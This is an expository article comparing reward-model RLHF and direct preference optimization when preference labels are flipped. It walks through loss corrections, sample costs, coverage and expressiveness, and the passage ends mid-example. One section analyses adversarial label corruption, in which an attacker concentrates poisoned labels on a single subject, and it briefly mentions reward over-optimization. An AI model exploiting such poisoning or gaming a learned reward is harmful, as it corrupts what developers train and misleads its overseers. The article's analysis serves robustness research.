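# Reward models and direct preference optimization under noisy preference labels

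## Label noise and the two ways of learning from preferences

A pretrained language model can predict text, but this is different from following instructions. Developers close much of the gap by training on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. There are two ways to do this. In two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Annotators make mistakes in either case, and researchers disagree about which method those mistakes harm more.

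### One comparison in both methods

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and one response recommends six minutes while the other recommends twelve. Six is the better answer, and most annotators will choose it. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make up a preference pair. The label is flipped if it marks the twelve-minute answer as preferred. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response labeled as preferred, and $y_l$ for the other. The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser" according to the label, so when the label is flipped, $y_w$ is the worse response.

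Both methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for its quality, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

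If the six-minute answer has a reward of 2.0 and the twelve-minute answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and about 82 annotators in 100 will choose the six-minute one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

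Nobody observes the true rewards, so two-stage RLHF estimates them. The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

averaged over all preference pairs. The quantity $\Delta$ is the margin, the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other. Take a reward model that already has the egg question right, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Under the correct label the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. Under a flipped label the margin is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70, and training can lower it only by moving the two scores towards each other and then past each other.

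The second stage trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy and which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response. The goal is a high score without too much drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could end up producing odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

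Developers usually optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the score. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score, and PPO raises the probability of responses that score above this estimate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO also clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step.

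The reinforcement learning stage uses no human comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In such a set-up, a mislabeled comparison can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

DPO gets rid of the detour with some algebra. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the fact that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

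$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward responses. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can afford to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

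Now recall that the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference policy. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. Then

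$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)$$

The term $\beta\log\rho(y)$ is the implicit reward, so a policy trained with DPO is also a reward model, and this term is its score for any response $y$.

In the egg example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that training has doubled the probability of the six-minute answer and halved that of the twelve-minute answer. The margin is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. To reach the explicit reward model's margin of 1.5, the odds of six minutes against twelve would have to grow by a factor of about 3.3 million. Small changes per token can produce this growth, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time). If each response has fifty tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the six-minute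 answer by a factor of about 1.16 and lower that of each token in the twelve-minute answer by the same factor.

Reward modeling and direct preference optimization both minimize $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ but obtain the margin $\Delta$ differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this shared margin to treat the two methods together in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. A flipped label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which reverses the sign of $\Delta$ in either loss. Any difference in how the methods cope with flipped labels must therefore come from the network that learns the margin, the amount of data, or the reinforcement learning that follows reward modeling but is absent from direct preference optimization.

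### What counts as noise

Researchers use "noise" for things that behave quite differently. Some noise occurs even when nobody makes a mistake. If the six-minute answer has a reward of 2.0 and the twelve-minute answer has a reward of 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 18 in 100 annotators will choose twelve minutes. Perhaps they skimmed the question or liked that answer's explanation. This randomness is useful because the reward model can learn from the 82-to-18 split that the gap is 1.5 and not 3 or 10. If all 100 chose six minutes, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and no finite gap would minimize it.

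Random flips come on top of that. With probability $\eta$, the flip rate, something reverses the label after the annotator has made up their mind, whatever the pair:

$$P_\eta(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = (1-\eta)\,P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) + \eta\,P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)$$

At a flip rate of 20 percent, the share of labels for the six-minute answer drops from 82 percent to 69 percent. Christiano and colleagues built a correction for such flips into their reward model in 2017. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the human answers uniformly at random, because people's error rate does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. Half of random answers are right, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent. The correction matters most when the reward difference is large. At a difference of 10, the Bradley–Terry model alone predicts one wrong choice in about 22,000, while the extra flips make it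 one in 20. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, also separate the two sources of noise, with one parameter for how random the choice is and another for the probability of a plain mistake.

Some labels are deliberately flipped at random to keep annotators' opinions private. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies a mechanism called randomized response, which reverses labels at a known rate. Under the paper's definition of privacy, a privacy parameter of 1 requires reversing about 27 percent of the labels.

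The much-cited estimate that 20 to 40 percent of preference pairs are noisy does not separate Bradley–Terry randomness from flips. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who give this range in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count as noisy any label that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's judgement. By that definition, the egg question is 18 percent noisy even without flips. Wang and colleagues repeat the range as a description of real datasets, and their analysis assumes that without noise the better response always wins, so every disagreement is treated as a flip. That simplification is legitimate, but it means that we can't use 20 to 40 percent as the value of $\eta$ in a model that also has Bradley–Terry randomness.

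Agreement rates between labelers are ambiguous in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the labelers erred independently at the same rate, that rate would be about 16 percent. But careful labelers could also agree this often without making any errors if many of the comparisons were close calls.

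Real mistakes also cluster in certain kinds of pairs, which is why, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object to the fixed flip rate. They describe labelling as two steps, a true intention that follows the Bradley–Terry model and then a flip whose probability depends on the pair. They estimate that probability from the responses' length, their perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is for the language model), and the implicit reward margin. Long or convoluted answers tire readers, who then make more mistakes. If the flip probability for some kind of pair exceeds one half, most labels for pairs of that kind are wrong when one response is clearly better, and collecting more of them does not help.

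When flips depend only on the margin, they are harder to distinguish from the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which uses labels indicating which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, simulates such flips by raising a temperature that divides the reward difference inside $\sigma$. The resulting labels still follow a Bradley–Terry model, but with smaller reward differences.

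Adversarial corruption is worse than any of the noise described above. In the corruption model of Zhou and colleagues, an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then sets the labels of up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs. If the dataset has 100,000 pairs and $\alpha$ is 1 percent, the attacker can set 1,000 labels. Random flipping at that rate would corrupt about 1 percent of the labels on every subject and be barely noticeable, but the attacker can concentrate all 1,000 on a single subject, such as boiled eggs.

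Gao and colleagues tested whether the kind of label noise matters, not just the amount. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogues, and compared random flips, Bradley–Terry noise, and noise from an inaccurate scoring model. At equal noise rates, they found no significant difference in harm. But the model is small by today's standards, and none of the three kinds of noise is adversarial.

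### Measuring sensitivity

A method's sensitivity to noise is how far its result falls below its own clean-label result as the flip rate rises. If $M(\eta)$ is the result after training at flip rate $\eta$, this drop is $M(0)-M(\eta)$. The two usual choices for $M$ measure different things.

Clean accuracy is the share of held-out, correctly labelled pairs that a model ranks correctly. It can be measured for an explicit reward model and, using the implicit reward, for a DPO policy. The held-out labels must be correct because even a flawless model scores only 80 percent when 20 percent of the test labels are randomly flipped. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6 percent of the time, close to the 72.6 percent rate at which the labelers agreed with each other.

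The other measure is the quality of the final policy's responses. Gao and colleagues use a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a trusted scoring model rates the trained policy's response above the reference policy's. Theorists such as Zhou and colleagues use the suboptimality gap, the average true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the learned one. The choice of measure matters for two-stage RLHF because clean accuracy evaluates only the reward model, not the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows, whether it helps or hurts.

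The decline also need not be linear. In the DPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points while noise stayed below 30 percent. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Others who cite this work, including Xu and colleagues, tend to quote the 30-point drop, which comes from this higher noise range.

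A less sensitive method is also not necessarily the better one. Suppose that method A reaches 90 percent with clean labels and 80 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent, while method B goes from 80 to 75. B is less sensitive because it loses five points to A's ten, but A is still the better choice for training on those noisy labels. If both declined linearly, B would catch up only at a flip rate of 40 percent. A method that left the reference policy unchanged would have no sensitivity to label noise, but it would be useless.

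The order can reverse in practice, though. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares plain DPO with DPO-PRO, a variant designed to withstand noise, on a task where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model turns commands about prioritizing health workers into reward functions. Without added noise, plain DPO scored 55.0 and DPO-PRO scored 35.3. At the lower of two noise settings, plain DPO scored 45.0 and DPO-PRO scored 63.9. Strangely, DPO-PRO's score rose by almost 30 points with worse data, so the sizes of these gaps are hard to trust, but the example shows why a ranking on clean labels cannot replace a ranking on noisy ones.

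### Two opposed intuitions

A common view is that a separate reward model makes the final policy less sensitive to label noise by smoothing over errors before the policy is trained. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits the explicit reward model with learning general preferences and so "effectively smoothing out noisy labels", and calls DPO highly sensitive to noise. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes DPO's overfitting on noisy data to the missing reward model. On this view, the reward model fits a single scoring function to all the labels, so one bad label about eggs has little effect among thousands of sensible ones about cooking, and the policy is trained only on the resulting scores. But DPO also fits a single scoring function, its implicit reward, to all the pairs. The argument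 needs a further reason why a network that outputs scores should average out mistakes better than a network that writes text.

The opposite intuition is that every extra stage of training can introduce errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a noisy reward model can pass its errors on to reinforcement learning. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning can amplify those errors until the policy over-optimizes, meaning that the learned reward rises while the true quality of responses falls. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use information theory to point out that a reward model can contain no more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that sampling new responses from the policy creates none, so on this view training a reward model first can only lose information.

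Swamy and colleagues, however, wrote their paper to explain why two-stage methods so often beat purely offline ones such as DPO. Better results do not show that reward models tolerate noise better, because, as the example of A and B illustrates, how well a method performs is separate from how fast its performance declines with noise. The information argument does not settle the question in DPO's favour either, since a step that discards information might discard mostly errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, concludes that the relative merits of DPO and two-stage RLHF depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is, and how badly the assumed preference model fits.

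## How flipped labels distort the ideal solution of each method

Random label flips create no difference between reward modeling and direct preference optimization when labels are unlimited and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. This ideal case is the simplest place to look for built-in protection against flipped labels, because any difference would have to come from the methods themselves and not from a shortage of data or a badly tuned optimizer.

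### The same distortion in both methods

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers the better of two responses with probability $p$. If labels flip at random at rate $\eta$, the share of labels favoring the better response is $q = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$.

Let $\Delta$ be the margin when the label names the better response, so that the margin is $-\Delta$ when the label names the worse one. With unlimited labels, the average loss on this pair is

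$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest when the fitted preference probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the noisy preference probability $q$.

This derivation doesn't depend on where the margin comes from, so the minimum is at the same value for explicit and implicit rewards. Wang and colleagues prove the result separately for each method, but only when $p$ is 1 and $q$ is $1-\eta$. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove it for DPO with any $p$ and find that flips move the fitted probability by $2\eta\,|p-\tfrac12|$. This shift is zero when $p$ is $\tfrac12$ and grows as the preference becomes more clear-cut.

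Suppose 90 in 100 annotators prefer the better response and the flip rate is 20 percent. The fitted probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The better response is still ahead, and subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

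Flips shrink the lead over an even split by the factor $1-2\eta$, but they cannot reverse it while $\eta$ is below one half. An ideal model trained with 40 percent of its labels flipped would still order this pair correctly, with a margin of 0.32. If clean accuracy drops in an experiment at a much lower flip rate, the experiment must differ from the ideal case.

The smaller margin affects the policy. In the ideal solution of both methods, the odds of one response against another equal the reference policy's odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either response. If $\beta$ is 1, the worse response's share of the two is 10 percent after training on clean labels and 26 percent after training on noisy ones. If $\beta$ is 0.1, no user would notice the difference, because the odds in favor of the better response are about 3.5 billion to one with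 clean labels and 35,000 to one with noisy labels.

For small margins, flips have nearly the same effect as a larger $\beta$, because they multiply the margin by about $1-2\eta$. Large margins shrink more, because $q$ cannot exceed $1-\eta$. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the fitted margin cannot exceed $\log 4$, or about 1.39, even if the true margin is 10. The noise therefore hides most of the difference between a good response and an excellent one when annotators compare each with a bad one.

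### What the tie depends on

The methods tie only if data is unlimited, the networks are flexible enough to express the solution, and optimization is exact, including the reinforcement learning in two-stage RLHF. The tie still holds when flip rates differ between pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that the derivation works pair by pair, and that a pair keeps its order as long as its own flip rate is below one half.

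Both methods assign a score to each response, so margins have to add up. If A leads M by 1 and M leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. Flips shrink large margins more than small ones, so the distorted margins do not add up, and even a perfectly flexible network cannot match them all.

This can lead to wrong rankings. Suppose that response A truly leads M by 2.2 and M leads C by 2.2, so A leads C by 4.4. Response B leads C by 4.6, which makes it the best of the four. Annotators compare A with M, M with C, and B with C, and 20 percent of the labels flip. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted margins are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.35. This puts A about 2.1 above C and B only 1.35 above C, so the model ranks A over B. The model orders every compared pair correctly but gets the order of A and B wrong because annotators never compared them directly.

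If annotators compare every pair, no set of scores reproduces all the noisy probabilities, so training produces a compromise. This design is common. For instance, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, generated four film reviews for each prompt and formed six pairs from them. Reward models and DPO reach the same compromise because they minimize the same loss over the same set of possible margins. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward gives the same margins, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability.

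### Loss corrections come in pairs

If the flip rate is known, the distortion is easy to undo on paper. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

and $(0.74-0.2)/0.6$ is indeed 0.9. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent formula for margins. They note, however, that it is no use once reinforcement learning has begun, because the formula corrects the margin of a pair, while the reward model at that stage scores single responses. The correction has to go into the loss.

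One way to do this is to let the model predict the clean preference and then apply the flips to its prediction before comparing it with the label:

$$-\log\big[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big] = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1} + \text{constant}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Wang and colleagues call this the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss when $\Delta$ comes from a reward model, and the Unbiased Direct Preference Optimization (UDPO) loss when it comes from the policy. With $a = 0$, each becomes the ordinary loss. Christiano and colleagues had already built a correction of the same form into their reward model in 2017, with $\eta$ at 5 percent.

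Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had also written down the version for DPO, in 2024, and rejected it as biased. Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label. With $\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) - \eta\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)}{1-2\eta}$$

A label that was correct before the random flip stays correct with probability $1-\eta$, and its loss is then the expression above. With probability $\eta$ it flips, which swaps $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ in that expression. Averaging over the two cases cancels the terms in $\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)$ and leaves $\mathcal{L}(\Delta)$, so the noisy loss equals the clean loss on average, whatever the margin. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same construction to reward models, and call the result robust PPO (rPPO) when PPO follows.

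One paper rejects a loss as biased and another calls the same loss unbiased because they use the word in different senses. The average rDPO loss matches the clean loss at every margin, while the average UDPO loss differs from the clean loss but has its minimum at the same margin. In the example, both losses lead to a fitted probability of 0.9 if $\eta$ is set correctly.

They do differ in how strongly a single label pulls on the margin. A label's pull is the size of the gradient that moves the margin toward the response marked as preferred. The table covers 100 labels for the example pair when the margin has reached its true value of 2.20. The better response is marked as preferred in 74 of them and the worse one in 26.

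| Loss | Pull of a label for the better response | Pull of a label for the worse response | Net pull of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model or DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | −16 |
| rDPO or its reward-model version | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0 |
| URM or UDPO | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0 |

Under the ordinary loss, the negative net pull lowers the margin to 1.05. rDPO prevents this by adding the same amount, $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, to the pull of every label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label therefore pulls harder in the wrong direction than in plain DPO, and that the method relies on correct labels being in the majority. URM and UDPO instead weaken the pull of labels that strongly contradict the model. At this flip rate, a label's pull peaks at one third when the margin is −0.69 and falls towards zero as the margin becomes more negative. Wang and colleagues report higher average win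 rates for URM and UDPO than for the rDPO-style corrections, in both reward modeling and direct training.

Not every popular correction moves the ideal solution in the right direction. Conservative DPO, a form of label smoothing that Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)$$

With unlimited data, label smoothing is equivalent to flipping the labels a second time. In the example, it lowers the fitted probability from 0.74 to 0.64 and the margin from 1.05 to 0.59. Label smoothing may still help against overfitting when data are limited, but it does not remove the distortion. It also has a reward-model version, which other researchers have used in two-stage RLHF.

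All the real corrections need a value for $\eta$, which developers rarely know. If they guess $\hat\eta$, rDPO, URM and UDPO all fit the probability $(q-\hat\eta)/(1-2\hat\eta)$. In the example, a guess of 25 percent instead of the true 20 percent gives a probability of 0.98 and a margin of 3.9. At 26 percent or above, the ideal margin is infinite.

Wang and colleagues claim that overestimating the flip rate is harmless with their losses. This follows from their assumption that annotators always prefer the better response before any flip, which makes the correct margin infinite anyway. With Bradley–Terry randomness, the claim holds only for the ranking of the responses. If the true flip rate is 20 percent, a guess of 26 percent gives a preference that 90 percent of people share the same infinite margin as one that everybody shares. The URM and UDPO losses stay bounded, whereas the average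 rDPO loss falls without limit once the guess exceeds 26 percent. The problem is the same for explicit and implicit rewards.

### The price of random flips in labels

A corrected loss has its minimum in the right place, but it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Suppose that $n$ annotators label the same pair. The share of labels for the better response will typically miss its expected value $q$ by about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. To recover $p$, the correction subtracts $\eta$ and divides by $1-2\eta$, and the division magnifies the error too. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the error grows by a factor of 1.67. Since errors shrink only with the square root of the number of labels, the same precision requires about

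$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 percent, 2.8 times at 20 percent, 6.3 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. Put the other way round, 100,000 labels with 20 percent flipped are worth about 36,000 clean ones, and with 40 percent flipped they are worth only 4,000.

The factor is accurate when annotators are almost evenly split on a pair, but too low when most of them agree. If 90 in 100 annotators agree, clean labels vary little. Flipping 20 percent of the labels turns the 90-to-10 split into a 74-to-26 split, so they vary more. Estimating $p$ as precisely as with clean labels then takes about six times as many labels, rather than 2.8 times as many.

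Flipped labels increase the number of labels needed, with or without the correction. They shrink the better response's lead over 50 percent to $1-2\eta$ times its former size, so even someone who only wants to know which response is better needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels when the two are close.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues study rDPO in a simplified model, in which the policy depends on a fixed set of features and the data cover those features well. They find that rDPO is guaranteed to reach a given quality with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels as plain DPO needs on clean labels, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. This is an upper bound, so rDPO might need fewer. Zhou and colleagues argue that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, at least for the flip rates above about 27 percent that strong privacy requires. Random flips make the two possible labels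 harder to tell apart before any training begins, and a reward model is also trained without the original labels.

### Adversarial labels

Flips chosen by an attacker are harder to correct for than random flips. Zhou and colleagues compare the two methods under both kinds of noise, using a linear model. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response. They also assume that the policy is log-linear, meaning the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of the same features plus a normalizing term, so only the weights are unknown.

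With these assumptions, each method reduces to logistic regression. The input is the difference between the features of the two responses, the output is the label, and the task is to estimate the weights. For two-stage RLHF they are the weights of the reward. For DPO they are $\beta$ times the difference between the weights of the optimal policy and those of the reference policy. The paper estimates both with one corrected loss, which for DPO is equivalent to rDPO. Suppose that an attacker corrupts a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels and that random flips at rate $\eta$ follow. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, the error in the weights is at most

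$$E = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma\,(1-2\eta)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have within the allowed range of margins. It is tiny when rewards can be large, because annotators then almost always agree and a label reveals little about the exact size of the margin.

The second term includes the effect of random flips and vanishes as the number of labels $n$ grows. The first term does not depend on $n$, so more data of the same quality cannot remove the effect of the attack. The square root also makes this term large even for small attacks. If the attacker controls 1 percent of the labels, $\sqrt\alpha$ is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 means limiting the attacker to one label in 10,000. The square-root dependence may be too pessimistic, since the known lower bound grows only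 in proportion to $\alpha$, and Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound that also grows in proportion to $\alpha$ for two-stage RLHF when the data vary enough in every feature direction.

The effect of an attack also depends on whether it comes before or after the random flips. If it comes after, the first term of the bound also grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)$ for both methods, because the correction magnifies every label, including the attacker's. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the same attack has five times the effect on the bound.

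The shared terms are less surprising given that the linear model gives the reward and the policy the same fixed features. This removes any advantage that a real reward model might have from learning better features than a policy does. The analysis shows that, all else being equal, the two training objectives do not differ in their vulnerability to adversarial labels.

### Coverage and pessimism

To get from an error in the weights to a loss of quality in the policy, Zhou and colleagues multiply $E$ by a factor for coverage, which is how well the preference pairs represent the responses that a policy might write. At this step the bounds for the two methods differ:

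$$\text{RLHF gap} \le C\sqrt{d\,\kappa(\pi^\dagger,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;E, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO gap} \le C\,B\sqrt{\kappa_\Pi}\;E$$

The gap is the suboptimality gap, $C$ is a constant, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. Since $B$ is typically about $\sqrt d$, the methods differ mainly in $\kappa$. For RLHF, $\kappa(\pi^\dagger,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is small if the data cover how one good policy, $\pi^\dagger$, differs from the reference policy. For DPO, $\kappa_\Pi$ is the worst value over every policy in the class, and it is often much larger. Because $\kappa$ multiplies all of $E$, poor coverage also increases the error that flipped labels can cause.

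Suppose the preference pairs include many answers that boil the egg for six or twelve minutes, but hardly any that cook it in the microwave. If the good policy recommends boiling for six minutes, the RLHF bound needs the data to cover only the boiling answers well, while the DPO bound needs good coverage of the microwave answers too.

The RLHF bound, however, applies to a special version of RLHF that is pessimistic about uncertain rewards. Its algorithm builds a set of all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the labels, scores each policy by the function in the set least favorable to it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Microwave answers do badly because some plausible reward function gives them a very low score. Standard PPO instead maximizes the score from a single reward model, even when no comparisons support that score. Zhou and colleagues give a guarantee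 for a greedy version of RLHF, which also uses a single reward estimate, only when the data cover every feature direction.

The results are also upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. For example, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved in 2024 that rDPO's gap shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ in the general case, and a year later Zhou and colleagues proved $n^{-1/2}$ for the same algorithm and the same random flips. Halving the first bound takes 16 times as many labels, and halving the second takes four times as many.

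There is stronger evidence that DPO needs wide coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO cannot guarantee a good policy without global coverage, which requires that no policy make any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does. For RLHF with online sampling, they prove that it is enough for this bound to hold for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy.

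DPO's loss depends only on responses that appear in the preference pairs. Suppose the reference policy recommends six minutes and twelve minutes with probability one half each and never recommends the microwave, and that with $\beta = 1$ the labels imply odds of nine to one for six minutes over twelve. The intended policy has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. But a policy with probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90 has the same ratio between six and twelve minutes, and therefore the same DPO loss, although it recommends the microwave nine times out of ten. RLHF samples responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to all of them, so the second policy's penalty would be infinite because the reference policy gives the microwave zero probability.

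Real language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty gives only finite protection. If the reference policy gives the microwave answer a probability of one in a trillion, the answer will not turn up in any realistic dataset. With $\beta = 1$, the reward model would have to score it about 27 points above the six-minute answer before the ideal policy favored it. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of about 2.7 points would be enough. Song and colleagues similarly note about their condition that a limited KL divergence always implies some coverage, but the constant can be exponentially large. Their result therefore gives standard RLHF an advantage without pessimism only if that constant is reasonably small.

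Song and colleagues also assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model without flips. Their theorem explains why DPO might produce worse policies than RLHF, but it does not compare how fast the two deteriorate as the flip rate rises.

A method can also protect against poor coverage without a separate reward model. *SquareχPO* (2025) presents a method that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, but uses a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than the KL penalty does. The paper claims that with corrupted or privacy-protected labels, this method needs coverage of only a single good policy and its gap shrinks as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. If so, the advantage in Zhou and colleagues' RLHF bound comes from caution about responses that the data do not cover, and developers can add that caution to either method.

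## What each model must learn from a limited number of noisy labels

When labels are scarce, the difficulty of each model's task matters. A common argument is that the reward model has the easier task because it only has to judge finished responses, whereas a DPO policy has to assign the right probability to every token in them. If learning to judge responses takes fewer labels than learning to write them, a reward model could be trained with more randomly flipped labels before its results suffered.

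A theorem by Swamy and colleagues limits what could cause such a difference. If the reward functions that the reward model can express are exactly the implicit rewards of the policies that DPO can express, both methods minimize the same loss over the same functions and find the same reward. Exact reinforcement learning on this reward then produces the same policy as DPO, so the reward model loses no information about human preferences that DPO would have used. The theorem requires the policy class to contain this policy, but it sets no condition on the number of pairs or the quality of their labels, so it also covers small datasets with many flipped labels.

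So scarce or flipped labels can make the two methods give different results only if their models also differ in which functions they can express, or in which of those functions training finds most easily.

### When a model cannot express the right answer

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when the reward model or the policy is too limited. It assumes unlimited labels and exact optimization, and judges a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. In the table, a reward model is adequate if it can express the true reward, and a policy is adequate if it can express the best policy for that reward.

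| | Adequate reward model | Inadequate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate policy | Both methods find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy, RLHF can do worse |
| Inadequate policy | RLHF finds the best policy it can express, DPO can do worse | Either method can win |

A small example from the paper shows how both failures arise. A prompt has three possible responses. A and B are good, with a reward of 1 each, and C is bad, with a reward of 0. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the reference policy produces each response with probability 1/3. The features of C lie exactly halfway between those of A and B, so a model that is linear in these features must give C the average of their scores, which means that if A and B get the same score, C gets it too.

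Suppose first that only the policy has this limitation. The reward model learns that C is bad. The policy cannot favor both A and B over C, so reinforcement learning moves nearly all the probability to one good response, say A, and C's share falls to about one in 22,000. DPO does not find this solution. Labels that rank A above C push the policy towards A and away from B, and labels that rank B above C push it equally in the opposite direction. The policy therefore stays at the reference policy, which writes C a third of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects labels on new responses during training, can fail in the same way.

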